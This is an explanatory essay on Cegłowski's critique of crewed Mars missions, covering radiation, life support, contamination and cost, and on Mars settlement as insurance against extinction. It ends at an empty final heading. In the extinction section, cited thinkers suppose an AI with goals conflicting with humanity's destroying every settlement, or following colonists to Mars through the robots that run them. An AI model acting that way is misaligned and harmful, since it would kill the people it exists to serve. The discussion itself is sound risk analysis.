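# Maciej Cegłowski's "Why Not Mars" and his critique of Silicon Valley techno-utopianism

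## The essay, its author and the two Mars programs it attacks

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and writer, published the essay *Why Not Mars* on his personal website, Idle Words, on 1 January 2023. He argues that people should not go to Mars, "at least not anytime soon", and that robots should explore the planet instead. The essay has 8,000 words and 66 footnotes, according to *We Don’t Need To Go To Mars*, a short notice on the blog kottke.org. It attacks both the plan of NASA, the American space agency, to land astronauts on Mars and the plan of Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, to settle people there.

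Cegłowski was born in Warsaw in 1975 and came to the United States at six. *This Guy Right Here*, the biographical page of his site, calls him "an ex-painter and computer guy" and describes the site, which he has kept since 2002, as mainly about travel and food. After working as an engineer at Yahoo, he founded Pinboard, a paid bookmarking service, in 2009. *Maciej Ceglowski*, a speaker biography from the web conference Webstock, lists him as Pinboard's only employee. He became known as a critic through conference talks between 2013 and 2017 on online advertising, surveillance and Silicon Valley. One of these, in 2016, argued against the fear of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Much of what he attacks can be called techno-utopianism, the belief that technology will solve humanity's main problems, though he does not use the word in the Mars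 essay.

Cegłowski's background is not in aerospace. In a later newsletter post, *The Plight of the Martian Farmer* (2026), he describes his method as downloading papers and reading them. The footnotes to "Why Not Mars" cite many of those papers, so readers can check much of the biology and engineering. But the essay's two headline numbers are his own estimates. He puts the cost of a landing at more than half a trillion dollars and says it could not realistically happen before 2050.

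### What "not anytime soon" means

Cegłowski supports exploring Mars with robots but objects to sending people, because a crewed mission would need life-support machinery that nobody can yet build reliably, cost far more than a probe, and bring microbes that could spoil the search for Martian life. He would rather spend the $11.6 billion that NASA requested for human spaceflight in 2023 on robotic probes and telescopes.

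The qualification in his thesis, "not anytime soon," fits some of these objections better than others. Better life support would answer the first. Cegłowski says he would drop the objection about microbes if scientists were sure that nothing could get from the spacecraft to a habitable spot, or confident that it would not matter if something did. No similar change would answer his comparison with robots. He grants that sending astronauts once made sense, when they were a cheap and light alternative to heavy machinery, but machines have improved enormously since then and crews have not. If that trend continues, the case against going will get stronger with time, and the qualification seems too mild.

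Timing is part of the difficulty. Earth orbits the Sun in about 365 days and Mars in about 687, so Earth catches up with Mars roughly every 780 days, or 26 months (1/780 ≈ 1/365 − 1/687). A flight from Earth is practical only during a short launch window in each cycle, and a crew on Mars faces a similar wait for the trip home.

In *The Shape of a Mars Mission* (2025), the sequel to the essay, Cegłowski explains that chemical rockets allow two kinds of mission. On a long-stay mission, the crew flies to Mars for six months, waits there for 17 months and flies home for six. On a short-stay mission, the crew leaves Mars after 30 to 90 days, but the return takes about 400 days and passes inside the orbit of Venus. Either trip lasts much longer than the 438-day record for a single spaceflight. A faster rocket helps less than one would expect, because most of the travel time saved becomes waiting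 time.

The launch windows also matter politically, because Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years and nearly every launch would fall under a different Congress. Cegłowski thinks NASA would have to keep the program funded through fifteen Congresses in a row.

### NASA's reasons

At the start of 2023, NASA's plan, called Moon to Mars, was to send astronauts to the Moon first and to Mars later. Its Artemis program was to return astronauts to the lunar surface, which nobody had visited since December 1972. In 2022 NASA had flown the Artemis capsule around the Moon without a crew, and it planned to start launching Gateway, a lunar space station, in 2024. NASA's Administrator, Bill Nelson, expected astronauts to reach Mars in the late 2030s. Presidents of both parties had made a Mars landing official policy.

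Cegłowski writes that NASA spent more on its Moon and Mars programs in 2022 than the National Science Foundation's entire budget of $8.8 billion. His total combines $6.79 billion for exploration, which is less than the foundation's budget, with $4.04 billion for running the International Space Station. He counts the station on the ground that research there almost entirely serves life support for the later missions. That view is defensible, but a reader who skips the footnote would not know that the comparison depends on including the station.

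Cegłowski's main charge is that NASA cannot say what the landing is for. His evidence is a press briefing in the summer of 2022, where a journalist asked Nelson to tell Americans in plain language why the agency wanted to send astronauts to the Moon and Mars. Cegłowski prints the reply in full. Nelson started with destiny, saying that people are explorers and adventurers by nature. For benefits at home, he described a corn farmer in Kansas who gets soil-moisture data from NASA. Then he listed what might happen before a landing. The James Webb Space Telescope would teach astronomers more about the universe, someone might find an asteroid with valuable metals, and by 2040 there might be evidence of life elsewhere. He finished with Lewis and Clark's expedition to the Pacific coast, which Thomas Jefferson ordered, and its results.

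Cegłowski objects that the programs Nelson mentioned have nothing to do with human spaceflight, let alone Mars. Satellites monitor the crops, and the telescope works without a crew. Without those examples, Nelson is left with destiny, exploration and Lewis and Clark, who, Cegłowski adds, were looking for an ocean of liquid water. He says Nelson's explanation was the most substantive he could find from NASA.

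In a footnote he tries an older source, a list of six reasons from a 1992 conference called "Why Mars?":

- Mars is the next step in humanity's expansion to the stars.
- Studying another planet helps scientists understand Earth.
- A joint expedition would bring nations together.
- The mission would produce new technology.
- It would inspire people.
- Its cost is reasonable next to other public spending.

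Cegłowski says only the first two have any connection to Mars, and a probe was already the better tool for the second in 1992. The others would apply to any large, difficult international project.

A spoken answer at a press briefing is weak evidence for Cegłowski's claim that the project has "no articulable purpose". Nelson did articulate purposes, though vague ones. Prestige or inspiration may be poor reasons to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but governments often act on them. The episode shows only that the head of NASA, asked directly, gave no concrete benefit that required people to stand on Mars. That is probably enough to support Cegłowski's practical demand that the agency justify the mission to the taxpayers who fund it.

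Cegłowski can find no reason for the Mars program, so he treats it as a religion and NASA's branch of it as a cargo cult, a group that copies the outward form of a past success in the hope that the rewards will return. In his account, NASA is re-enacting the Moon landings to regain the budgets and public attention it had in the 1960s. The comparison is funny, but as an explanation it depends heavily on his not having found a better one.

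Landing on Mars has remained an official goal since the essay appeared. In his inaugural address of January 2025, President Donald Trump promised to plant the American flag there, a pledge that Scientific American's *We're Not Going to Mars Anytime Soon* quotes with open disbelief. The lunar part of the plan, meanwhile, has been delayed. Cegłowski (2026) recounts in *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly* that in early 2026 NASA added an Artemis flight, a docking test near Earth in 2027, and moved the first Moon landing to the flight after it. He considers a working lunar base a precondition for Mars, so by his reasoning Mars has been delayed too.

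### Musk's plan

Musk's plan rests on Starship, a very large reusable rocket that would refuel in orbit, land on Mars and refuel there from robotic factories for the return trip. In January 2023 the complete rocket had not yet flown, although Musk was talking of landing people within the decade. The two programs also overlapped. NASA had hired SpaceX in April 2021 to turn Starship's upper stage into the lander for Artemis, as Cegłowski notes in *Musk on Mars*, a chronology of Musk's promises.

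Cegłowski admires SpaceX's rockets and finds the company's energy a relief after NASA, but he complains that Musk has shared no plan for anything after launch, such as what the crew will eat or how they will wash their socks. Musk has called life support "actually quite easy", but Cegłowski considers it the hardest practical problem in space travel and thinks only NASA and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, know enough to make it work for the length of a Mars trip. He adds in a footnote that SpaceX's managers presumably have a more realistic plan that they keep from Musk, and that he is criticizing only Musk's version.

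Cegłowski objects that Musk turns every technical discussion into a debate about Musk's character, but then does something similar himself. He writes that with any other founder, SpaceX's record would oblige people to take its Mars plan seriously, then lists Musk's broken promises in other businesses. Broken promises are a fair reason to distrust a timetable but a weaker reason to reject a design. His better argument, made more fully in the 2025 sequel, where Musk hardly figures, is that engineers would still have to test life support on flights that last for years, however many Starships there are.

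### Why settle Mars at all

NASA proposes to visit Mars, while Musk wants people to settle there because of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Some of these risks are natural, such as an asteroid impact, and others are created by people. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that people create new risks much faster than nature does, since neither nuclear weapons nor designer pathogens existed a century ago. The multiplanetary argument is that a self-sufficient settlement on another planet would protect humanity from extinction, where self-sufficient means that it would survive if supplies from Earth stopped for good.

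Longtermism and transhumanism often come up alongside the multiplanetary argument. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Longtermists have an obvious reason to care about extinction, but so do other people, since it would also kill everyone alive at the time. Transhumanism is the view that technology should carry humans beyond their present biological limits, which strictly has no bearing on which planet they live on. A person could accept the multiplanetary argument and reject both outlooks, or be a longtermist and think Mars is a waste of money.

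Cegłowski gives existential risk one paragraph in the essay. He describes the belief that humanity must spread to the stars or die as part of "a transhumanist worldview", names Musk as its spiritual leader, reports Musk's wish to make Mars a backup for civilization, and jokes about the sort of settler who would go. He does not estimate any risk to humanity or argue that a settlement would fail to reduce it. He uses the word "transhumanist" once and never mentions longtermism or AI, although his whole 2016 talk was about the dangers people expect from AI. Readers therefore have to compare the two texts to find any argument common to both.

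### The sequels

*Why Not Mars* ends with a notice that "The Shape of a Mars Mission" will follow the next week, but the sequel appeared more than two years later, on 20 February 2025. Cegłowski wrote the first essay as the introduction to a longer work and put off much of the proof. In the footnotes, he promises later sections on life support, the body's decline in weightlessness, artificial gravity, microbes and the rules against contamination, as well as a full justification of the half-trillion-dollar figure. The sequel covers the types of mission and what they require of a spacecraft, but does not include that justification.

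It does clarify the thesis, because Cegłowski writes that a crewed mission is possible but can't be done quickly, and that anyone who wants to explore Mars within a lifetime will have to do it without a crew. In between, in *The Lunacy of Artemis* (May 2024), he argued that NASA's lunar program costs more than the Apollo landings of 1969 to 1972, achieves less, and exposes its crews to risks that Apollo's engineers would have refused.

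People are still discovering both Mars essays. In August 2026, *Manned Mars Mission Miscellanea*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, quoted them at length. Its writer had thought the Mars mission was "a bit of a joke" and was glad to see someone push back.

Since early 2026, most of the series has moved to a newsletter, "Mars for the Rest of Us". Cegłowski announced it on his site that March as a way to turn five years of notes into weekly essays, for $5 a month. The announcement lists several of the topics he had promised in 2023, including artificial gravity and the effects of weightlessness on eyes and bones, though most of those posts are for paying subscribers. Two of the free posts are the chronology of Musk's promises and *A Primer on Long-Duration Life Support*, in which he again ranks life support as the biggest technical obstacle to sending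 people.

Cegłowski's newsletter had more than 1,000 subscribers by 5 July 2026, when he published *The Plight of the Martian Farmer*. The post is about what people would eat on Mars, a question he had put to Musk in passing in 2023. His best evidence is Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the early 1990s, growing their own food and going hungry much of the time. Half an acre could feed seven of them adequately, or about 280 square meters per person, while NASA gives 50 as enough. Cegłowski allots 100 square meters per person for his own Martian farm. He puts it underground, under electric lamps, because a glass dome would let in too little sunlight for staple crops and almost all of the cosmic radiation.

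## The case for robots over astronauts, and the replies

Cegłowski objects to a crewed mission because of life support, microbes and cost, and also because doctors do not know what years away from Earth would do to a crew.

### The missing medical research

Weightlessness weakens astronauts' bones and can damage their eyes. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity, and as Cegłowski points out, nobody knows whether that is enough to stop or slow the damage. Engineers need to know before deciding whether to spin the spacecraft for artificial gravity, which would make it much harder to build. He thinks the Moon is the only practical place to do the research, but its gravity is less than half that of Mars, so the results might not carry over.

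This gap may matter less for a long-stay mission than he suggests. Each flight would last about six months, roughly a normal tour on the International Space Station, and doctors have decades of experience with those. Only the 17 months on the surface would be new. Cegłowski warns that the damage could be worse in partial gravity than in none, but he admits this is counterintuitive.

Radiation is the more serious unknown. Cosmic rays include a small share of heavy ions, which on Earth exist only in particle accelerators. Earth's bulk and magnetic field shield the space station from most of these ions. They can harm cells far from their path, and biologists do not understand how. In a footnote to the 2023 essay, Cegłowski cites an estimate that a 40-year-old woman would have a 3% to 21% chance of dying from the radiation of a 940-day mission. To narrow that range, researchers would have to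 keep animals beyond Earth's magnetic field for years and then watch them for tumors.

Even average radiation doses on a Mars mission would exceed NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts per astronaut. The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026), a report released in December 2025 on what astronauts should study there, gives average rates of 1.84 millisieverts a day in deep space and 0.64 on the Martian surface. At those rates, an astronaut on a long-stay mission would receive about 660 millisieverts in flight and 330 on the ground, or 990 in all. An astronaut on a short-stay mission would receive more, roughly 1,100, because nearly all of the mission would be spent in space.

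Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and longtime campaigner for Mars missions, considers the danger manageable. In *The Mars Dream Is Back*, published in The New Atlantis, he writes that about a dozen veterans of long station flights have received cosmic-ray doses equal to those of a round trip to Mars, without significant effects on their health. He puts their added cancer risk at about 1% each.

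A dozen people are too few to settle the matter. If the true risk were 5%, there would be a 54% chance (0.95^12) that none of them had developed cancer. The National Academies describe the doses on a Mars trip as well outside the experience of human spaceflight, and heavy ions, Cegłowski's main worry, are the radiation station crews have been exposed to least. Still, some volunteers would probably accept a risk of several percent. Cegłowski claims that no amount of money could speed up the program, but he acknowledges that he is assuming NASA will not let them take that risk.

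### Life support and the way home

Closed-loop life support keeps a crew alive by recycling its air, water and waste. The nearest thing to a working example is on the space station, and it breaks constantly. Cegłowski reports that in 2023 the station needed 21 new charcoal filters and a new blower for its carbon dioxide remover, then another blower when the replacement failed. The longest anyone has lived in space without a delivery from Earth is 128 days, about an eighth of a long-stay mission.

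Packing more spares would not solve this, because a problem elsewhere in the system can make a part fail. An early urine recycler on the station clogged with calcium lost from the astronauts' bones. Engineers normally test parts separately and combine their failure rates, but that only works if the parts fail independently. With life support, they have to run the whole system for the length of the mission, fix what broke and start again, and each round takes years. The orbiting ship would also have to sit empty for 17 months while the crew was on the surface, then work again for the trip home.

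Carrying more supplies might avoid some of these problems. Cegłowski grants in a footnote that a Mars mission need not recycle everything, although it would at least have to recycle water. NASA treats a closed loop as a requirement. A cheap heavy rocket would make it easier to carry supplies instead, but in the two Idle Words essays Cegłowski doesn't work out how far this could reduce the need for recycling.

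Astronauts on the way to the Moon can turn back if something breaks. Cegłowski writes that a crew bound for Mars would lose that option within a few days of launch, and that their only early way home would be a long loop that reached Earth about two years after departure. He illustrates the risk with a toy model of a 30-month flight in which there is a 3% chance each month that a critical system fails. After that, each further month carries a 5% chance that another failure kills the crew.

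The crew gets home safely if no critical system ever fails, or if one fails in month k and the crew survives the 30 − k months that remain:

0.97^30 + Σ (k = 1 to 30) 0.97^(k−1) · 0.03 · 0.95^(30−k) ≈ 0.40 + 0.28 = 68%

An abort option shortens the dangerous period. If the crew can always be home within six months of the first failure, the exponent 30 − k is at most 6, and the chance of a safe return rises to 85%. With a three-month abort, it is 92%.

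As Cegłowski says, the inputs are notional, so 68% is not an estimate for any real mission. The model also leaves out repairs by the crew. Better equipment can make up for the missing abort option. If the monthly chance of a critical failure falls from 3% to 1%, the crew gets home 87% of the time even without one. The long trip therefore requires very reliable equipment, which someone could in principle build. Cegłowski objects that nobody could show the equipment was reliable enough without many years of test flights, and Zubrin says little about that in his article.

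### Contamination

Forward contamination, or carrying Earth microbes to another world, would be a reason to keep people off Mars even if they could survive the trip. A crewed base would leak microbes. Biologists have found life kilometers down in Earth's crust, and bacteria that stay viable for years on the outside of the space station, so Cegłowski thinks some part of Mars could probably support life from Earth. If a microbe got there, scientists who later found signs of life might never know whether that life was Martian.

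The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination, and an international scientific body, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), writes the detailed guidelines. Under the 2024 version, neither robots nor people may contaminate "Special Regions", places where Martian life might exist or Earth life might take hold. The limits can be as low as 30 spores on a spacecraft's surfaces. Engineers can sterilize a probe to roughly that standard, but they cannot sterilize an astronaut.

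Planetary protection rules would keep crews away from gullies, caves, methane sources and underground water, which are the places most worth visiting. Cegłowski expects astronauts to land somewhere less interesting and operate robots from inside a sealed habitat, as controllers in California already do from home. The comparison is a little unfair, because a signal can take 22 minutes each way between Earth and Mars. A crew on Mars could steer a rover in real time, though that is a modest benefit for the money.

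The National Academies agree with him about what the guidelines imply. Their report ranks the search for life first among 11 scientific goals and concludes that the guidelines, as they stood, would stop astronauts from achieving that goal. The committee calls this a "conundrum", says it has neither the expertise nor the authority to resolve it, and recommends that NASA help to change the guidelines. NASA may well be able to do so. SpacePolicyOnline's *Human Exploration of Mars Gets a Science Strategy* (2025) notes that the agency and a board of the Academies have long dominated negotiations over the guidelines. COSPAR has issued new ones since the committee finished its work.

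According to SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies*, an article about a 2021 study, NASA cannot make companies follow the guidelines on private missions, and the US government had not yet chosen a regulator that could.

The harm contamination would do depends partly on what Martian life is like. Zubrin suggests that it might store its genetic information in something other than DNA, in which case nobody would mistake it for bacteria from a spacecraft. But meteorites may have carried life between the young planets, so Martian microbes could look like unfamiliar Earth ones. The National Academies point out that scientists can compare DNA from a sample with databases of known organisms. Cegłowski would presumably answer that most of Earth's microbes are not in any database.

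Some specialists are more hopeful. In *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars*, Spry (2024) reports that a series of workshops found evidence that a crewed mission could control contamination. Researchers must first establish how microbes would escape, travel and survive on Mars, and agencies and companies must accept a common way of judging the risk. Cegłowski would drop his objection on similar terms, but he wants the answers before anyone commits to sending people.

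### What the money would buy

Cegłowski says that sending robots costs about a hundredth as much as sending astronauts. His main example compares $264 billion, from a study of a possible landing by 2033, with $3.5 billion for Curiosity, the rover that has explored Gale Crater since 2012, a ratio of about 75.

Cegłowski would move $11.6 billion a year to probes and telescopes, taking $7.4 billion from the Moon and Mars programs and $4.2 billion from the space station. By his rule of thumb, a large planetary mission costs $5 billion and a smaller one $1 billion, so the money would pay for two large missions and a small one every year. NASA now launches about one major project per decade.

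His half-trillion-dollar total for a landing is much less well supported, because he does not show how he reached it in either of the two Idle Words essays. In the first, he gives only a few prices in a footnote, such as $4.2 billion for each launch of NASA's Moon rocket and $250 billion for the space station so far. In the second, he mentions "a trillion dollars" in passing. The $264 billion study is the only outside estimate he cites for a landing, and it is about half his own figure. But the argument for robots does not depend on the higher figure, since $264 billion would still pay for about 50 large probes.

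### What a geologist could do in a minute

In *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2012) argues that such comparisons ignore how much more a person can do. The Apollo 17 astronauts covered 35.7 kilometers of the Moon in three days, while the rover Opportunity took eight years to cover about the same distance on Mars. Apollo's crews brought back 382 kilograms of samples from more than 2,000 spots, compared with the 0.32 kilograms that three Soviet robots brought back from three spots.

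Crawford also quotes Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, who wrote that a person could do most of what a rover does on a perfect day in under a minute. A field test at a crater in the Canadian Arctic supports a smaller advantage. Researchers compared a person in a spacesuit with a rover that operators steered from California, and concluded that people could be 10 to 100 times as productive per unit of time.

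Crawford's most striking figure is that Apollo produced over a thousand times as many scientific papers per day of fieldwork as Spirit and Opportunity. But the two rovers spent about 400 times as many days on the ground, so Apollo produced only two or three times as many papers in total. By his figures, Apollo cost about $175 billion in 2011 dollars, and the rovers cost about $1 billion for their construction and first 90 days. The rovers therefore produced far more papers per dollar, so their slowness matters less than it seems.

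Crawford has a good reply, which is that Congress funded Apollo for geopolitical reasons and the scientific work added only about $2.1 billion, or 1.2% of the total. That comes to $348 million for each of the six landing sites, less than any of the Mars missions he compares it with. He expects politics, industry and jobs to drive future crewed missions too, so scientists will get more for their money by joining them.

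If this argument is right, Cegłowski's plan for the $11.6 billion may fail, because Congress could cancel the astronaut missions and spend the savings on something other than probes. But the argument is advice to scientists about what to do if a Mars program is going ahead anyway, not a reason to start one.

### The National Academies' list

The National Academies' committee was in a similar position, because NASA sponsored its study and asked what the first crews should investigate, not whether to send them. The committee therefore assumed that others would solve landing, life support, fuel production and crew health. It did not try to answer Cegłowski's objections about medicine and life support, and its report cannot be used to rebut them.

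Astronauts might add flexibility, because they can survey a site, notice something unexpected and change the plan within the hour. Each mission could probably also bring home tens of kilograms of rock. Drilling is the best example of what people might add. Radiation has damaged organic molecules near the surface, so scientists want samples from below two meters and perhaps as deep as ten. To look for anything still alive, they may have to reach liquid water two to five kilometers down, and the National Academies say that current deep drills need people to run them.

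This is a better argument for astronauts than any NASA's Administrator gave in 2022. But it faces the contamination problem, because a crew that drilled down to liquid water would be opening the most likely home for Martian life.

The rest of the list is less persuasive. Only four of the 11 goals are purely about Mars: life, the water and carbon dioxide cycles, geology and dust storms. The other seven are at least partly about keeping people, plants, animals and equipment going there. Cegłowski similarly complains that space station crews have little time for science and tend to spend it studying how space affects them. The Academies also expect astronauts to spend only about 20% of each Martian day, or roughly five hours, on science.

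### Zubrin's program

Zubrin agrees with Cegłowski on a surprising number of points. In The New Atlantis he calls NASA's lunar program a scheme for spending money, and he sees no use for its planned station near the Moon. He wants a program with a clear purpose, which for him means science, a challenge to the young and, eventually, settlement.

Zubrin would send robots first. He would use the $10 billion that NASA expected to spend on returning a small set of samples from Mars to buy 20 missions averaging $500 million each, with rovers, helicopters and drills for many different sites. A larger robotic expedition, launched by 2028 if all went well, would then prepare a base and make fuel for the return trip. The first crew would leave in 2031 and find a fueled ship waiting.

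SpaceX's Starship would launch everything, but Zubrin considers it too heavy to bring a crew home. Refueling one on Mars would take 600 tons of methane and oxygen and about 600 kilowatts of continuous power. Solar panels supplying that power would cover 60,000 square meters and weigh 240 tons. He proposes a smaller ship, the "Starboat", that could return to Earth on 120 tons of propellant. With 100 tons, it could take a crew on a round trip to sites up to 2,200 kilometers from their base, which would answer the complaint that astronauts would be stuck at one safe and boring spot.

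The engineering is more specific than anything Cegłowski found in Musk's plan, but the timetable is hard to believe because it leaves no time for the multi-year tests of life support. The first half of the program is close to what Cegłowski wants. Twenty cheap robotic missions would be worth flying whether or not a crew ever followed, and they might show whether a crew was needed.

### Evidence since 2025

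A robot has since made what may be the most important discovery on Mars so far. In September 2025 NASA announced that its rover Perseverance had found a possible biosignature, a feature that living things may have produced, in an ancient mudstone. In his newsletter, Cegłowski called the case for past life "very strong". Proof will probably require studying the rover's samples in laboratories on Earth, but in January 2026 Congress withdrew its support for the existing Mars Sample Return program, which was to bring them back.

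That helps both sides a little. A rover found the rock without any astronauts, as Cegłowski would expect. But Crawford had warned in 2012 that robotic missions were becoming too expensive for science budgets, and sample return is the clearest example. Crawford also thought that scientists needed a robotic sample return before people could responsibly go to Mars, so losing that mission is a setback for crewed missions as well.

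Another of Crawford's claims has proved too strong. Centauri Dreams' *Reasons for a Human Future in Space* (2012) quotes him as saying that robots will "never" be able to make decisions on the spot in the field. In December 2025 Perseverance drove two routes that an AI model had planned from orbital images, after engineers had checked the commands. Planning a route is much easier than recognizing an important rock that nobody expected, but any advantage astronauts have because robots make poor decisions will shrink as robots improve.

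Newer evidence has weakened the case for one of the places Cegłowski most wanted to explore. In 2023 he wanted to know whether anything lived in the lakes that radar seemed to show under Mars's south polar ice, though he noted that scientists disputed the finding. In November 2025 a team using a different radar reported only a faint echo from the best-known site, where liquid water should have produced a strong one. His argument about contamination doesn't depend on these lakes, because scientists still expect liquid water deep underground elsewhere on Mars.

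Artemis II was a more direct test of his judgment. The Orion capsule's heat shield had lost large chunks during its return from the Moon on an uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA concluded that trapped gas had blown them out and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere, but kept the same kind of shield for Artemis II. In March 2026, days before the launch, Cegłowski called the capsule unsafe. He objected that NASA was relying on the same models that had failed to predict the damage, and wanted the capsule to fly without a crew first.

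The four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 and came home safely. Cegłowski had written that they probably would, so the outcome does not refute him, and one safe flight cannot show whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 10%. The flight gave NASA the test at lunar return speed that he said the heat shield needed, although with people on board. It lasted only about ten days, so it settles very little about Mars.

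## Mars as insurance against extinction

Musk wants to send people to Mars so that the human species would survive if something killed everyone on Earth. Robots can study Mars more cheaply than astronauts can, but they cannot carry on the species, so comparing rovers with human geologists does not rebut his argument.

### One planet as a single point of failure

Musk (2017) writes in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* that people will either stay on Earth until some extinction event or spread to other planets. He has no "immediate doomsday prophecy" and does not say what the event would be, only that history suggests there will be one.

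SpaceX has since put the same argument to investors. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share offering, the company writes that life on one planet exposes civilization to threats nobody can predict or control. It presents settlement as "species-level redundancy". City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* quotes a blunter phrase from the prospectus, "a single point of failure", the engineering term for a part whose loss brings down the whole system.

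The argument is older than SpaceX. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought every surviving civilization had to become spacefaring for "the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive" (quoted by the philosopher David Thorstad in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, 2022).

A settlement is a backup only if it is self-sufficient. A city that grew its own food but imported its antibiotics and computer chips would still die if supplies from Earth stopped, though more slowly. Musk accepts this and wants a city that is "not merely an outpost". He puts the threshold for self-sufficiency at a million people, which would take 10,000 trips at 100 passengers per ship. He imagines a fleet of about 1,000 ships and expects this to take 20 to 50 launch windows, or 40 to 100 years from the first flight.

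He also wants to cut the price of moving to Mars from $10 billion per person, his optimistic figure for an Apollo-style program, to about $200,000, the price of a typical American house at the time. A million people could then go for $200 billion, less than half of what Cegłowski expects a single landing to cost.

### What Cegłowski answers

Cegłowski responds that Musk has no real plan for anything after launch. He calls SpaceX "the Fyre Festival with rockets", after a 2017 luxury music festival in the Bahamas whose guests arrived to find tents and very little food. He describes Musk's plans for shielding crews from radiation as "electromagnetic handwaving". He is harsher about microbial contamination, which Musk dismisses as inevitable and unimportant. He calls the plan to land cargo in bulk as soon as possible "particularly cynical", because it would contaminate Mars so thoroughly that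 there would be nothing left to protect.

Life support is a bigger problem for a settlement than for a visit because it has to work forever. At Cegłowski's figure of 100 square meters of farmland per person, a million people would need 100 square kilometers of underground fields, much more than the land area of Manhattan.

These are good reasons to doubt that a self-sufficient city will exist in the next few decades, but they do not show that such a city would fail to protect humanity. A reader very worried about extinction could accept everything in the essay and still conclude that governments should spend far more on life support.

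Such a reader could also set aside the objection about microbes. The philosopher Ian Stoner has argued that people ought not to colonize Mars because this would violate a duty of scientific conservation, and that nothing outweighs this duty. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, takes no position on the duty but argues that other considerations would make violating it permissible. Cegłowski's worry about contamination is close to Stoner's, so the same reply applies. Most people would probably accept losing some evidence about Martian life if a settlement greatly reduced the risk of extinction, so much of the reply's force depends on how large the reduction would be.

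### Dangers that reach both planets

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that a second planet would help against disasters that strike each planet independently, but some disasters would strike both.

Suppose that in any century each planet has a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone on it, and that there is another 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. If all humans live on Earth, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. With a self-sufficient settlement on Mars, it falls to

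0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01² ≈ 1.01%

Adding the second planet removes almost all of the local risk but does not reduce the shared risk. Adding a third would lower the total risk only to 1.0001%.

These inputs are invented, and most real dangers are neither purely local nor purely shared. Ord expects war, disease and tyranny to spread between planets sometimes. He thinks an AI whose goals conflict with human ones would probably destroy every settlement if it destroyed one, so he treats it as an almost purely shared danger.

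Thorstad agrees. He grants that settlement could greatly reduce natural risks, since an asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But he finds it hard to believe that a machine could take over the Earth and then fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars, or that attackers could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen and not be able to get it to Mars.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, made a similar point to Musk in person. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that when Musk told him people needed Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on them, Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

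Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, points out that sending a hostile AI to another world requires a recipient as well as a sender. A settlement could in principle refuse to run software from Earth, but SpaceX's plans make this difficult. As Roytburg (2026) explains in *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*, a colony would need robots to build its habitats, grow food and make fuel. The AI controlling them would have to run on Mars, because signals from Earth take too long. Mars would therefore already have a system that could receive the hostile AI, quite possibly one running the same company's software. A settlement without AI would be safer from this danger but much harder to build.

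Distance is better protection against disease. Launch windows are rare and the trip takes about six months, so most infections would become apparent on the way. If a laboratory on Earth accidentally released an engineered virus, people on Mars would have a good chance of escaping it. Thorstad's example is a deliberate attack, which makes settlement look less useful than it would be against accidents.

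### Ord's estimates

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6. He also estimates the risk from each main danger and warns that the true values could easily be three times higher or lower.

The table multiplies several of his figures by guesses at the share of such disasters that a Martian settlement might survive. The calculation is an illustration, and neither Ord nor Thorstad made it. It generously assumes that the settlement is self-sufficient for the entire century.

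| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century | Assumed share a settlement survives | Reduction in total risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | all | 0.01 |
| Asteroids and comets alone | 1 in 1,000,000 | all | 0.0001 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | all | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | all | 0.1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | half | 1.7 |
| AI with goals that conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |

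On these assumptions, the total risk falls from 16.7% to about 14.3%. If that were right, the benefit would be enormous and the multiplanetary argument much better than Cegłowski's joke suggests. But about 70% of the benefit comes from reducing the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, and most of the rest depends on a guess about AI that Hassabis would reject.

Asteroids add little to the case for Mars as insurance. SpaceX tells investors that it does not want humans "to have the same fate as dinosaurs", but on Ord's figures, a Mars colony that could survive 1% of AI catastrophes would reduce existential risk a thousand times as much as one that could survive every asteroid impact.

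The benefit also shrinks if the settlement comes late. If the first ship left in 2031 and the city took Musk's 40 to 100 years to become self-sufficient, it would reach that point between 2071 and 2131. It would protect people for about half of the century Ord considers at best, and possibly for none of it.

Natural dangers matter more over longer periods, as the simplest model in Thorstad's paper shows. If the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − r)/r centuries. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, that is five centuries, and removing every natural danger would add only about four months. But if people had already eliminated the dangers they create themselves, leaving only the natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, they could expect to survive for about a million years, and a settlement that cut that risk by 90% would add another nine million.

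Protection from asteroids is therefore valuable mainly to a civilization that is already safe from its own technology. This is a better argument for "not anytime soon" than anything Cegłowski says about extinction. It does not apply to pandemics, where protection would be most useful early.

### Refuges on Earth

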